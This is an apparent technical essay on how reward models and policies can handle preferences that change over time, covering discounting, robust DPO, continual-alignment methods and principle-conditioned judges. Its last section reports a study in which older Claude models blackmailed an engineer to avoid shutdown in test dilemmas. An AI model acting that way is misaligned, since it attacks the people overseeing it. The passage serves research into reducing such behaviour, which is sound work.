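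The window does better than the discount only if the developer chooses its length well. A window of 39 steps has about the same effective number as γ = 0.95, but only 51% of its data reflects the new preferences, compared with 65% of the weight under the discount. In Son and colleagues' simulation, the best window matched NS-DPO's final accuracy but took more training steps, and longer windows did worse. NS-DPO was less sensitive to its setting.

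Restarting means discarding everything at regular intervals and learning again from scratch. This removes old preferences completely, but leaves the reward model with very little data just after each restart. With an interval of 40 steps, the developer in the example would restart at steps 41 and 81 and happen to get the timing exactly right. With an interval of 30, the last restart would be at step 91, and half of the new judgements would be discarded.

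With change detection, the developer restarts only when something has clearly changed. To find out, the developer has people judge old pairs again or checks whether the reward model predicts new comparisons as well as it used to. A reversal like the one in the kettle example, from 73% to 12%, would show up with a dozen or so judgements of the pair at each date. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 73% to 68% would take about 1,300 judgements at each date. Checking accuracy on new comparisons is cheaper, but distribution shift can also lower accuracy. Meta's September reward model, for example, did much worse on October's comparisons, and restarting then would have thrown away judgements that were probably still correct.

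*Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* (2026) provides some further evidence for discounting. Its bandit algorithm, which used discounted regression, handled both gradual and periodic drift. However, the simulation changed the context of the decisions, and the competing algorithms did not account for preferences or drift, so the results don't isolate the benefit of the discount.

### Preparing for a shift in advance

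All of these methods need new judgements to follow. Distributionally robust training needs none, because it prepares the policy for a range of possible preferences. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, developed two versions of DPO that minimise the worst loss over all datasets within a certain distance of the real one:

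$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{Q\,:\,D(Q,P)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\text{DPO loss}\big]$$

P is the distribution of the training data, Q is a possible future distribution, and ρ sets how far Q may be from P. One version measures the distance D with the KL divergence and the other with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far the data would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Both versions substantially improved alignment in experiments where preferences shifted.

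In the kettle example, the emoji list wins 73% of comparisons in the data. Suppose the developer allows for anything from 60% to 86%. The worst case for a policy that favours the list is 60%, so robust training puts the list ahead by 0.4 instead of 1. If the range is wide enough to include 50%, the safest policy favours neither the list nor the paragraph. It never favours the paragraph, which people now prefer, because the data give no reason to expect a change in that direction. Robust training therefore makes sense as protection until new comparisons arrive, or against differences between groups of users. Once people have clearly changed their minds, a developer would do better to use their new judgements.

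### How much do real preferences drift?

The simulations reverse half or more of all preferences, so it matters how much people's preferences really change. Most datasets can't show this. Widely used RLHF datasets rarely have the same person rate the same output twice, so *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) used PRISM, which contains some repeats, and examined cases in which a person had scored identical content differently. Only one case (2%) looked like a genuine preference that hadn't settled yet. The others looked more like opinions made up on the spot, no real opinion, or measurement flaws.

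Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people 60 times per session which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the choices twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks, answers to a repeated choice differed 6% to 20% of the time, and more often on harder choices. For the 153 least consistent people, models trained on one session also tended to become less accurate as more choices went by. This suggests some real change in their preferences, though they may have been answering more randomly.

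Keswani and colleagues note that the right way to handle changes in a person's answers depends on why they change. Giving recent choices more weight makes sense if the person has really changed their mind. If they are just inconsistent, all their answers are equally informative, and discounting the older ones makes the estimate noisier.

The largest measurement comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and choose a winner, call it a tie, or say that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period, and for the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose for the same voter over time (1.90 points a month) and on easy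 English prompts (1.30 points).

People's standards had risen, but their ranking of the models was steady. When they did pick a winner, they were as likely to pick the stronger model in August 2024 as in January. The stronger model's share of wins had fallen by several points during 2023, when there were far fewer votes.

When people's standards rise, their scores for all responses fall by about the same amount. This change cancels out in training on comparisons, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the differences between scores. It doesn't cancel out in thumbs-up ratings or in rules that accept responses above a fixed quality, so an unchanged model would appear to be getting worse. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) uses the same cancellation to train agents from scores that people give while watching them. It converts ten consecutive scores, covering five seconds, into 45 comparisons. Someone who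 gradually becomes stricter over an hour applies nearly the same standard to all ten scores, so the comparisons are hardly affected.

However, the Arena result doesn't show that tastes stayed the same. A model's share of wins depends on accuracy, length, tone and everything else about its answers, so voters could have come to like emoji less and some other feature more without changing which model usually won. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (2026) found such a change in 124,000 reviews for ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Human reviewers stopped giving higher scores to papers with complex vocabulary, but an AI rater with fixed settings still did. The AI rater's scores agreed with people's almost as well as people's agreed with one another, so overall agreement didn't reveal the problem.

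If people change only one part of their taste, as these reviewers did, a single γ also discounts all their judgements that still hold. That is a reason to look for methods that discount only the outdated judgements.

A change in the raters can look like a change in the system. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) adjusted an AI evaluator to match one wave of human ratings and used it to select new research ideas. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second wave, but an old idea gained 0.44 points when people rated it again, though it hadn't changed. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) found that the batch explained 1.4% of the variation in one set of scores, and the batch and rater together explained 16.2%. It recommends giving part of every batch to two raters and keeping at least one rater from batch to batch. This separates strict raters from lenient ones,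 but if all of them become stricter together, the system still appears to have got worse. Repeating fixed items solves that problem. On Chatbot Arena, subtracting the monthly changes on other models' pairs reduced the average drift from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

None of these studies found changes close to the wholesale reversals used to test NS-DPO. The steady rise on Chatbot Arena over 15 months also fits poorly with the assumption in *PEARL* (2026) that preferences settle after a transition. Its simulations leave out continuous drift as unrealistic for that reason. For ordinary chat comparisons, the evidence points towards discounting old judgements only mildly. A developer could choose the discount by holding out some of the newest comparisons, training reward models with several values of γ, and keeping the value that best predicts the held-out comparisons. Newer comparisons also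 come from newer policies, so a value below 1 could predict best even if nobody had changed their mind. To rule that out, the developer would add some old pairs to the held-out set and have people judge them again.

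## Learning new preferences without losing the old ones that still hold

Suppose a shop trains a customer-service model on comparisons collected in January. In some comparisons, people preferred answers that give customers 30 days to return goods, and in others they preferred answers that refuse to reveal another customer's orders. In June the shop cuts the return period to 14 days but keeps its privacy rules. The January judgements about refunds are **superseded**, because the same people would choose differently today, while the judgements about privacy still hold and are **standing**.

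Discounting preference data by age weakens old preferences that still hold as much as those that have changed. Researchers in continual learning, who study how to train a model on one task after another, have methods for protecting what the model learned earlier, but they usually assume that all of it is still wanted.

### Continual PPO

*CPPO* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024) adapts PPO to a sequence of tasks. Its motivating example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when government policy and public opinion changed from one stage to the next. A developer could retrain from scratch on all the data, as Anthropic did each week, but this takes a lot of computing and requires keeping old data, which privacy rules may forbid. Its method, Continual PPO, starts each task's policy from the previous task's and trains it against a reward model updated on the new comparisons.

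The program sorts each response by its reward and by how likely the policy was to write it. Each of these values counts as high if it is at least 0.85 standard deviations above the average, and low if it is at least that far below. The response's category sets two weights. One controls how strongly the policy learns from the response, and the other controls how strongly training keeps the response's probability where it was.

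| Probability | Reward | Category | Learning weight | Retention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High-performance | Raised | Raised |
| High | Low | Overfitting | Raised | Lowered |
| Low | High | High-variance | Raised | Lowered |
| Low | Low | Noisy | Lowered | Lowered |
| Either one in between | | Normal | 1 | 1 |

Likely responses that score well are worth protecting. Likely responses that score badly should become rarer, and rare ones that score well should become more common, so retaining the model's old behavior would hinder both changes. Rare responses that score badly may be noise, so the model learns less from them.

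For each token, training maximises

$$w_{\text{learn}}\,L_{\text{PPO}} \;-\; w_{\text{keep}}\,\big(\log \pi - \log \pi_{\text{previous}}\big)^2 \;-\; c\,L_{\text{value}}$$

The first term contains PPO's usual clipped objective. The second penalises any change in the token's log probability since the previous task, and the third trains the value model. Setting the learning weight to 1 and the retention weight to 0 gives ordinary PPO.

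In the simpler version, the weights change linearly with distance from the average, between limits of 0.5 and 2.5. A response 1.7 standard deviations above average on both measures gets learning and retention weights of 2. If its reward were 1.3 standard deviations below average instead, its retention weight would drop to the minimum of 0.5. In the other version, the program learns the weights for each batch, following the table while keeping them close to 1.

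### How much Continual PPO forgot

Zhang and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 model to summarise Reddit posts, first about relationships and then about 28 other subjects, such as books, travel and cooking. The reward model had 1.3 billion parameters and learned from about 52,000 comparisons in the first task and 40,000 in the second. The judge was a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the comparisons.

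In the table, forgetting is the drop in the judge's score on relationship posts after the second task. A negative number means the summaries improved. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is an older method that slows changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks.

| Method | Score after task 1 | Score on task 2 | Forgetting | Final score on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, with no protection | 2.63 | 2.55 | 0.144 | 2.50 |
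| PPO, with a protected reward model | 2.63 | 2.69 | 0.080 | 2.61 |
| PPO, retrained on all data | 2.63 | 2.73 | 0.061 | 2.67 |
| PPO with EWC | 2.83 | 2.82 | 0.040 | 2.80 |
| Continual PPO, simple weights | 3.02 | 2.98 | −0.164 | 3.10 |
| Continual PPO, learned weights | 3.18 | 3.09 | −0.161 | 3.21 |

Continual PPO scored best and was the only method whose summaries of relationship posts improved during the second task. But most of its lead has little to do with remembering old preferences. It was already 0.55 ahead of ordinary PPO after the first task, when there was nothing to forget, and at the end it was 0.60 ahead of PPO with the same protected reward model. The new loss seems mainly to have made training more stable.

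Fixing the retention weight at 1, which protected every response equally, lowered the score after the first task to 2.48, below ordinary PPO, and raised forgetting to 0.051.

A harder test gave a less impressive result. The team divided 18 Reddit question-and-answer forums into three groups, chosen so that a reward model trained on one group did badly on another, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama on each in turn. On a scale from 0 to 1, the final average score was 0.890 for Continual PPO, 0.879 for retraining on everything and 0.874 for PPO. Results varied by about 0.04 between runs, so these differences could be chance. Retraining on everything caused the least forgetting.

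### What Continual PPO would do with the refund rule

If the updated reward model has learned the 14-day rule, an answer that says 30 days is a likely response with a low score. The program puts it in the "overfitting" category, lowers its retention weight and trains the policy away from it. So Continual PPO can drop outdated behaviour, provided that the reward model gives it a low score.

That is hard to guarantee, because the reward model is also protected against forgetting. The team trained it with memory aware synapses, a method that resists changes to parameters with a strong influence on the model's earlier outputs. After the second task, its accuracy on the relationship comparisons fell by 2.4 points with this method and by 4.7 points without it. The theory behind Continual PPO also assumes that the old and new reward models give about the same scores on old prompts. The shop wants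 stable scores for privacy prompts, but the scores for refund prompts have to change.

The policy could also get worse at protecting privacy. It writes responses only to the new task's prompts, so if nobody asks about other people's orders in June, training never directly checks how it answers those questions.

### Staying near earlier optimal policies

Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *COPR*, skip reinforcement learning and use the formula for the best policy. For each prompt they consider only the responses that people have ranked:

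$$P^*_t(y) = \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y|x)\;e^{\,r_t(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{t-1}(y'|x)\;e^{\,r_t(x,y')/\beta}}$$

Z cancels, so the program can calculate each response's ideal share exactly. Training brings the policy's own shares close to these targets. The reward r comes from the response's rank and has an upper limit, which stops training from pushing the winner's probability ever closer to 1.

To prevent forgetting, the program stores some prompts from each earlier task with their target shares. The policy must not end up further from those old targets than it was when the new task began. If it does, the program increases the penalty until the policy is back within that limit.

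A 7-billion-parameter Llama was trained to answer questions, then to summarise Reddit posts, and finally to continue film reviews in a positive tone. COPR's final average score was 0.778, compared with 0.742 for Continual PPO, 0.758 for DPO with 5% of the old data mixed in, and 0.786 for retraining on all the data. Average forgetting was 0.019 for COPR, 0.031 for Continual PPO and 0.024 for DPO. Without the constraint, COPR's forgetting rose to 0.056.

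In the kettle example, this constraint can preserve a superseded preference. With β = 1, the January target share for the emoji list against the paragraph is 48%, and the new rewards in June lower it to 11%. If the policy starts exactly at the January target and that prompt is in memory, the allowed distance is zero. Any move towards 11% then violates the constraint and increases the penalty, so the more the new judgements contradict the outdated preference, the more the method penalises following them.

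### LifeAlign

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LifeAlign*, intervene both during and after training on each task. During training, they multiply the DPO loss by a factor that shrinks when the policy already has a comparison right:

$$-\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)^2\,\log\sigma(m)$$

Here m is the margin by which the policy prefers the winning response, measured as in DPO. A comparison keeps 91% of its usual loss at m = −3, 25% at m = 0, and only 0.2% at m = 3. The program also saves 20% of each task's comparisons and mixes them into later training. These old comparisons have little effect unless the policy has started to get them wrong.

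Training changes a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Afterwards, the program removes the weakest components of the change as noise. It then halves the part of the remaining change that lies along directions used by earlier tasks' changes, and keeps the rest whole. For example, if an earlier change was (1, 0) and the new one is (−4, 3), the program adds (−2, 3) to the model.

The test had six tasks, covering general instructions, question answering, harmlessness, helpfulness, safety and truthfulness. LifeAlign, applied to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and scored by another language model, finished with an average of 57.4 out of 100. Plain training in sequence reached 39.7, the team's version of Continual PPO 46.1, mixing in old data 49.1, and training on all six tasks together 57.0. Scores on earlier tasks rose by an average of 1.3 points after LifeAlign trained the model on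 later ones, but fell by 10.2 with Continual PPO. One competing method gained 3.3 points on this measure but finished at only 34.0, so a good forgetting score can mean that a model never learned much.

Continual PPO's results vary widely across these three papers, from improving on old tasks to losing 10 points. Li and colleagues found that it forgot slightly less than LifeAlign when Mistral was the starting model. The rankings depend on the tasks and models, and each new method performed best on its own team's tests.

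LifeAlign would also struggle with the refund rule. Undoing an old change often means moving back along the same direction, and LifeAlign halves movement in that direction. The saved comparisons also push the policy towards the old rule. Suppose the new comparisons all favour 14 days, and the 20% saved from an equally large old batch all favour 30. Ordinary DPO would settle where the policy's margin implies an 83% preference for 14 days, matching the data. With LifeAlign's loss, it would settle at 65%, because the old comparisons regain weight as soon as the policy starts to contradict them.

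### When later training harms earlier preferences

Training on a new task does not always make a model worse at the old ones. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on one objective and then another, with no safeguard against forgetting. They tested four pairs of objectives, each in both orders. Accuracy is the share of unseen comparisons on which training moved the model towards the preferred response, relative to the original model, so 50% means no overall effect. The second column comes from the runs in the opposite order, at the point when the model had trained only on the other objective.

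| First objective, then second | Accuracy on first, trained only on second | Accuracy on first after stage 1 | Accuracy on first after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, then helpful (Anthropic's data) | 41% | 67% | 61% |
| Helpful, then harmless (Anthropic's data) | 38% | 66% | 55% |
| Verbosity, then coherence | 45% | 86% | 80% |
| Coherence, then verbosity | 51% | 66% | 57% |
| Harmless, then helpful (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 74% | 96% | 96% |
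| Helpful, then harmless (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 51% | 67% | 57% |
| Following instructions, then honesty | 86% | 85% | 88% |
| Honesty, then following instructions | 84% | 82% | 84% |

In the three cases where training on the second objective alone also taught the first, nothing was lost. In the other five, accuracy fell by 6 to 11 points. A developer could therefore train a copy of the original model on only the new comparisons and test it on the old ones. If accuracy there rises well above 50%, the old preferences are probably safe. (Eight cases from one model are a small basis for a rule.)

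After training on a new preference, the policy's old preferences can strengthen in some comparisons and weaken in others, which an average doesn't show. When helpfulness training followed harmlessness training on Anthropic's data, the policy's preference for the winning response grew in 47.5% of the harmlessness comparisons. When the order was reversed, it grew in 39.3% of the helpfulness comparisons, and the largest losses came in comparisons where the policy had been most confident.

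Bhandari and colleagues also checked whether the second stage directly opposed the first, and found that it hardly did. The two objectives would change the adapter in almost perpendicular directions, between 88 and 90.4 degrees apart. The team suspects less direct causes of forgetting, such as the model no longer seeing the earlier data. This is hard to reconcile with LifeAlign's account of forgetting. If LifeAlign's changes were as close to perpendicular, halving the shared part would make almost no difference, and more of its benefit might come from removing noise.

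The experiments contain no true reversals of preference. In Anthropic's data, less than 1% of prompts appeared under both the helpfulness and harmlessness objectives, and the team found no pair of responses in which the preferred one had switched. Helpfulness training still weakened harmlessness, even though no new comparison contradicted an old one. The shop's privacy rule could be weakened in the same way.

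### Whether a later round can change a model's values

A preference round might also barely change the policy. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied when a model's values form. They asked models with 3 to 8 billion parameters 550 questions on 11 contested topics at many points during training. GPT-4o classified five answers to each question as supporting, neutral or opposing, and the team tracked how the average probability of each stance changed.

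Fine-tuning on example answers, the stage before preference training, had a large and early effect. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 on real ChatGPT conversations raised its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, with most of the rise in the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, moved it towards support instead, by 0.15.

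Preference training on two standard datasets generally changed the models' positions less than fine-tuning did. On abortion, immigration and climate action, support rose by 0.05 to 0.20 with PPO, by 0.01 to 0.07 with DPO, and by 0.11 to 0.27 with SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model. Bhatia and colleagues call this minimal drift, though 0.27 is not small compared with the effects of fine-tuning. They attribute the difference to the data. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected responses took similar positions and differed in length, tone or style, so the comparisons contained little information about values.

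For 9,453 prompts, the team then created pairs of answers that did differ, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. It trained one set of models to prefer the supporting answers and another to prefer the opposing ones. The table shows how much the probability of the preferred position rose for the Llama model fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations.

| Topic and preferred position | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
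|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

A later round can therefore greatly change a model's expressed values if the comparisons are about those values. The ranking of the algorithms is less certain. The team attributes PPO's small effect to the KL penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow more drift. But DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of the other two algorithms, so it took much larger steps.

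Large production models may also get much of their behaviour from the earlier stage of fine-tuning on examples. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026) compared the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only been through pre-training and this fine-tuning. Their results on safety tests were very similar, though the team cautions that this may not be true of other model families.

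For the shop, this means a few hundred comparisons about politeness won't teach the new return period. The shop needs pairs in which one answer gives 14 days and the other gives 30. If the fine-tuning examples still contain the 30-day rule, the shop should correct those too, or the next model trained on them will learn the old rule again.

### What dates cannot tell the developer

The shop's refund and privacy comparisons both date from January, so any method that uses only dates must give them the same weight. If there are 1,000 of each and the shop adds 200 refund comparisons in June, 83% of the refund comparisons still favour the old rule when all are weighted equally. If the weight of a comparison halves each month, the new ones get 86% of the weight on refunds, but the 1,000 privacy comparisons count as only about 31. A method that protects all earlier learning keeps the privacy rule,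 but it also keeps the old 30-day return period.

*Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning for language models (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), argues that methods for continual alignment have to reweight competing preferences instead of treating everything learned earlier as equally reusable. To set those weights, a developer needs information that ordinary comparisons leave out.

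The content of the comparisons gives a little evidence about which old preferences still hold. If new judgements about refunds consistently contradict old ones on similar prompts, the old ones are probably out of date. A few contradictions are weak evidence, because labellers often disagree. A lack of new privacy comparisons is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the rule still holds or that nobody has asked labellers about it.

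Recording the reason for each judgement would help more. If labellers note that an answer won because it gave the correct return period, then in June the shop can find those comparisons and remove them or swap the winners. Answers that won for being polite can stay, even if they mention 30 days, as long as someone corrects the number. If the shop also writes down how the rule changed, it can see which reasons no longer apply.

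The shop also needs to record which purchases each rule covers. Customers who bought something in May may still have 30 days to return it, so the old comparisons remain correct for them even though the refund preference has changed for others. The model can learn this difference only if the prompt includes the purchase date.

Some preferences change without an announcement, as when customers tire of a chatty tone. The developer can detect these changes by having people judge old pairs of responses again, topic by topic. A dozen repeat judgements per topic are enough to catch a large reversal, so checking 50 topics would take about 600. The developer could then give less weight to old judgements on topics where opinion has moved and preserve the rest.

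## Changing the written standard instead of collecting new judgements

When the shop cut its return period from 30 days to 14, it put the new rule in writing. Anyone who reads the rule can tell which of two answers about refunds is now correct, but an ordinary reward model never sees it, and has to learn the change from labellers who have. The alternative is a reward model that reads the standard along with the prompt and the responses:

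$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1,s) - r(x,y_2,s)\big)$$

Here s is the standard, which can be a list of principles, a rubric, or a few example judgements. The score changes when the developer edits s, whereas in NS-DPO it depended on the date. The reward model's parameters stay the same.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), an early example, used a language model instead of human labellers to compare responses for harmlessness, based on a list of written principles. An ordinary reward model then learned from those comparisons, so changing a principle still required new labels and retraining the reward model. With OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024), a language model checked responses during training against short statements, such as that a refusal sounded judgemental, and the training program added the result to the reward.

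### The reward changes at once, the policy later

In the kettle example, a developer could add a line to the standard saying that people no longer want emoji lists. The scores would go from 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 1 and −1 as soon as the reward model used the new standard. But the β = 0.25 policy would still write emoji lists 95% of the time until it was trained further, because changing the reward doesn't change the policy's parameters.

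In the meantime, the developer can have the policy write several responses and use the edited reward model to pick one. With 16 responses per prompt, people would still get an emoji list 41% of the time, because all 16 responses from the concentrated policy are often emoji lists. With the β = 1 policy, four responses would cut the share to about 1%. The developer can also put the new rule in the system prompt, which OpenAI changed first when ChatGPT began flattering people.

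### A reward model that follows stated principles

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to read a principle, a prompt and a set of responses, reason in writing, and score and rank the responses. They wrote 200 principles about content, logic, structure, style and tone, and kept 50 of them for testing. Four large language models ranked the training responses by how well each followed its principle, and a program kept the orderings that most of the four supported. This gave about 4,000 examples, equivalent to 173,000 comparisons, without any human labels. They trained the model with GRPO, penalising it more for reversing two responses that were far apart in quality than two that were close.

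For the test, two people checked rankings made in the same way, and the team kept the 1,002 that both accepted. The table shows how often each judge ordered a pair of responses correctly.

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| RewardAnything, without written reasoning | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, before this training | 71.3% |
| RewardAnything, trained and tested without principles | 67.4% |
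| Three conventional reward models | 63.0% to 71.4% |

RewardAnything handles principles it hasn't seen before about as well as a much larger model. (GPT-4.1 was one of the four models that produced the rankings, so its score is probably too high.) However, a judge that was never shown a principle was still right about two-thirds of the time, so many of these pairs can be ranked on general quality alone. The shop needs a judge that reverses its ranking of the same two refund answers when the rule changes from 30 days to 14. The test doesn't directly show whether RewardAnything would do this, because language models wrote new responses for each principle.

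There is better evidence that a written principle can override a judge's habit. The hard section of one public benchmark pairs short, correct answers with longer, well-formatted ones that are wrong. Yu and colleagues told every judge to put accuracy before length and presentation. Conventional reward models got between 35% and 56% of these pairs right, Qwen3-8B got 74%, and RewardAnything got 84%. Qwen3-8B, a general language model that could follow the instruction, already had most of RewardAnything's advantage over the conventional models.

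The team also trained a policy this way, using 2,000 prompts and one long principle. The principle called for refusing harmful requests, not refusing safe ones, and declining gently with an alternative. Anthropic's reward model had learned little about good refusals from the company's 2022 harmlessness comparisons, but here the developers could describe one. The trained policy refused slightly fewer safe requests than before, still refused unsafe ones, and offered alternatives more often, but this was a single stage of training. A reward model that reads principles is still a learned model with errors the policy can exploit, and new text won't necessarily correct them.

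### Example judgements in place of a principle

People often can't say what they want but can choose when they see it. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, had a model read a new person's past choices and predict the next one without any retraining. In the version they analysed mathematically, each response has a list of features, and the model estimates the weight θ that the person gives each feature from

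$$\hat\theta = U^{\top}\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} z_j\,\Delta_j$$

where Δ is the difference in features between the two responses in example j, z is +1 or −1 depending on the choice, and U is a matrix that stays fixed after training.

However, the average of z levels off as the reward gap grows. It is 0.46 for a gap of 1 and 0.96 for a gap of 4, only about twice as much. Suppose everyone in the training data gave accuracy and brevity a weight of 1 or −1, and the two answers in each example differed by one point on one of these. The model learns to multiply 0.46 by 2.16 to get 1. For someone who gives accuracy a weight of 4 and brevity a weight of 1, it then infers weights of 2.1 and 1. Now suppose one answer is one point more accurate than another but three points less brief. This person would favour it by 4 − 3 = 1, but the model predicts the opposite preference, 2.1 − 3 = −0.9.

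Sun and colleagues seem to overstate this as a limit of choices themselves, which no amount of data can overcome. Their proof concerns a simplified one-layer transformer that can only multiply averages by a fixed matrix. Given enough choices, an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit would recover the gap of 4 for someone who picks the more accurate answer 98% of the time.

Their remedy uses the time people take to choose. In a standard model from psychology, evidence builds up at a rate equal to the reward gap g, plus noise, until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. Strong preferences therefore lead to quick decisions, and

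$$g = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{average of } z}{\text{average response time}}$$

People decide in about half the time when the gap is 4 instead of 1, which makes up for the levelling off. The averages have to come from several people who have the same preferences and judge the same pair.

In a simulation with GPT-2, using response times raised accuracy on people unlike those in the training data from 69.4% to 87.5%, but lowered it on people like those in the training data from 92.5% to 90.5%. The simulated people followed the psychological model exactly, which real people don't. In data from 42 people choosing between foods, accuracy on people held out from training rose from 58.1% to 60.5% with four examples and from 63.1% to 70.5% with sixteen. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times can be hard to collect reliably. People judging long chatbot answers would presumably spend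 much of their response time reading.

When preferences change, a developer could replace January's examples with sixteen from June and get a different reward immediately. This still requires new judgements, but far fewer than retraining would.

### Preferences that people can edit

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) starts from choices but turns the inferred preferences into sentences that people can correct. A language model lists reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, then condenses them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as emotional depth for films. For each dimension, the language model compares options and a regression finds the matching direction in the text's numerical representation. The preference model then needs only one weight per dimension.

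After each choice, people see what the model would conclude from it, for example that they like emotional depth, and can change it. The program fits the weights θ by minimising

$$-\sum_t \log\sigma(\theta^{\top}u_t) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta-\bar\theta\|^2$$

where u is the chosen option's advantage on each dimension, θ̄ comes from the edits, and μ sets how much the edits count.

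About 900 people made 20 choices each, half about moral dilemmas and half about films. The named dimensions alone predicted unseen choices 7 to 8 points better than the same number of random directions. The table shows how many more points the edits added.

| Type of edit | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove each statement | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Choose from five levels, from "skip" to "love" | +2.3 | +2.6 |

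Edits helped most when the model had seen only a few choices. People preferred the edited description of their tastes in all four cases, including the one where editing didn't improve accuracy. The comparison isn't exact, because the descriptions they saw used different settings from those used to measure accuracy. An editable profile can therefore please people without predicting their choices any better, so a developer should test it on new choices before trusting it as a reward.

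An edit is also combined with the old choices rather than replacing them. Consider a single dimension, whether an answer is an emoji list. Suppose 20 choices from January imply a weight of 1, and in June the person edits it to −2. With μ = 1, at the top of the range that worked best for the dilemmas, the formula gives a weight of 0.44, so the model still ranks the list above the paragraph. Reversing the order would require a μ above 2.3. Wojtowicz and colleagues designed the edits to correct what the model concludes from a choice, and combining edits with choices makes sense for that purpose. But when the person has changed their mind, the developer should drop the old choices on that dimension.

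The team also derived 15 dimensions for chatbot responses, including conciseness, structure and depth. These dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between responses, compared with about 15% for films and dilemmas. The team didn't test the chatbot dimensions with people.

### Relabelling the old comparisons

A judge that reads the new rule can also update stored comparisons, which a developer can then use with an ordinary reward model or DPO. The judge estimates how people would judge each old pair today, which Ackermann and colleagues' weights did not do.

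The shop would show the judge each January pair along with the June rule. If the old winner still wins, the shop keeps the comparison. If the old loser gives the 14-day period, the shop swaps the two. But if the loser is wrong in some other way, such as telling the customer that the shop accepts no returns at all, swapping would teach the policy to say the same. The shop then needs a new answer that is better than both.

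Relabelling every comparison would make some correct labels wrong. Suppose the judge is right 82% of the time, and the shop has 1,000 refund comparisons whose labels are now wrong and 1,000 privacy comparisons whose labels are still right. Relabelling all 2,000 would leave 1,640 correct, while relabelling only the refund comparisons would leave 1,820. Relabelling fixes outdated judgements but not distribution shift, because the responses still come from January's model.

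### OpenAI's new Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. On October 29, 2026, the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the change by saying that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The requirement changed through a company's decision on a known date, rather than through a gradual shift in users' tastes.

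The revision's date is public, which makes it easier to set the discount for sudden switches. Son and colleagues had to assume a date. But the revision didn't replace everything. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI retired most of the detailed style guidance and kept stronger defaults, such as approaching questions objectively. An earlier version, summarised in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, asked for a warm, empathetic style by default and gave guidance on formatting. If labellers judged responses by that version, their choices about tone might now be out of date while their choices about objectivity still applied.

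Under the Spec, style should now adapt to what people prefer, so a developer still needs users' judgements to learn their preferences. The Spec is firmer on flattery. A user can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't treat what the user seems to want to hear as such a request. A reward based on thumbs-ups can't make that distinction, but a judge that reads the Spec is at least given it.

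Here too, the policy takes time to catch up with the written standard. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new text and that it is trying out new training methods.

### How far training on principles carries over

Even with a perfect reward, training covers only some of the situations the policy will meet. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional dilemmas in which older Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on invented scenarios much like these dilemmas brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the training scenarios.

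Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas worked better. It produced the same improvement on the test with one twenty-eighth of the data, even though the conversations looked much less like the test. The model also did better on a broader audit. The team suspects that the advice taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. It then trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic explains the values it wants Claude to have and why. *Teaching Claude Why* reports that these documents, together with stories about AIs behaving well, cut misbehaviour in the dilemmas by more than two-thirds.

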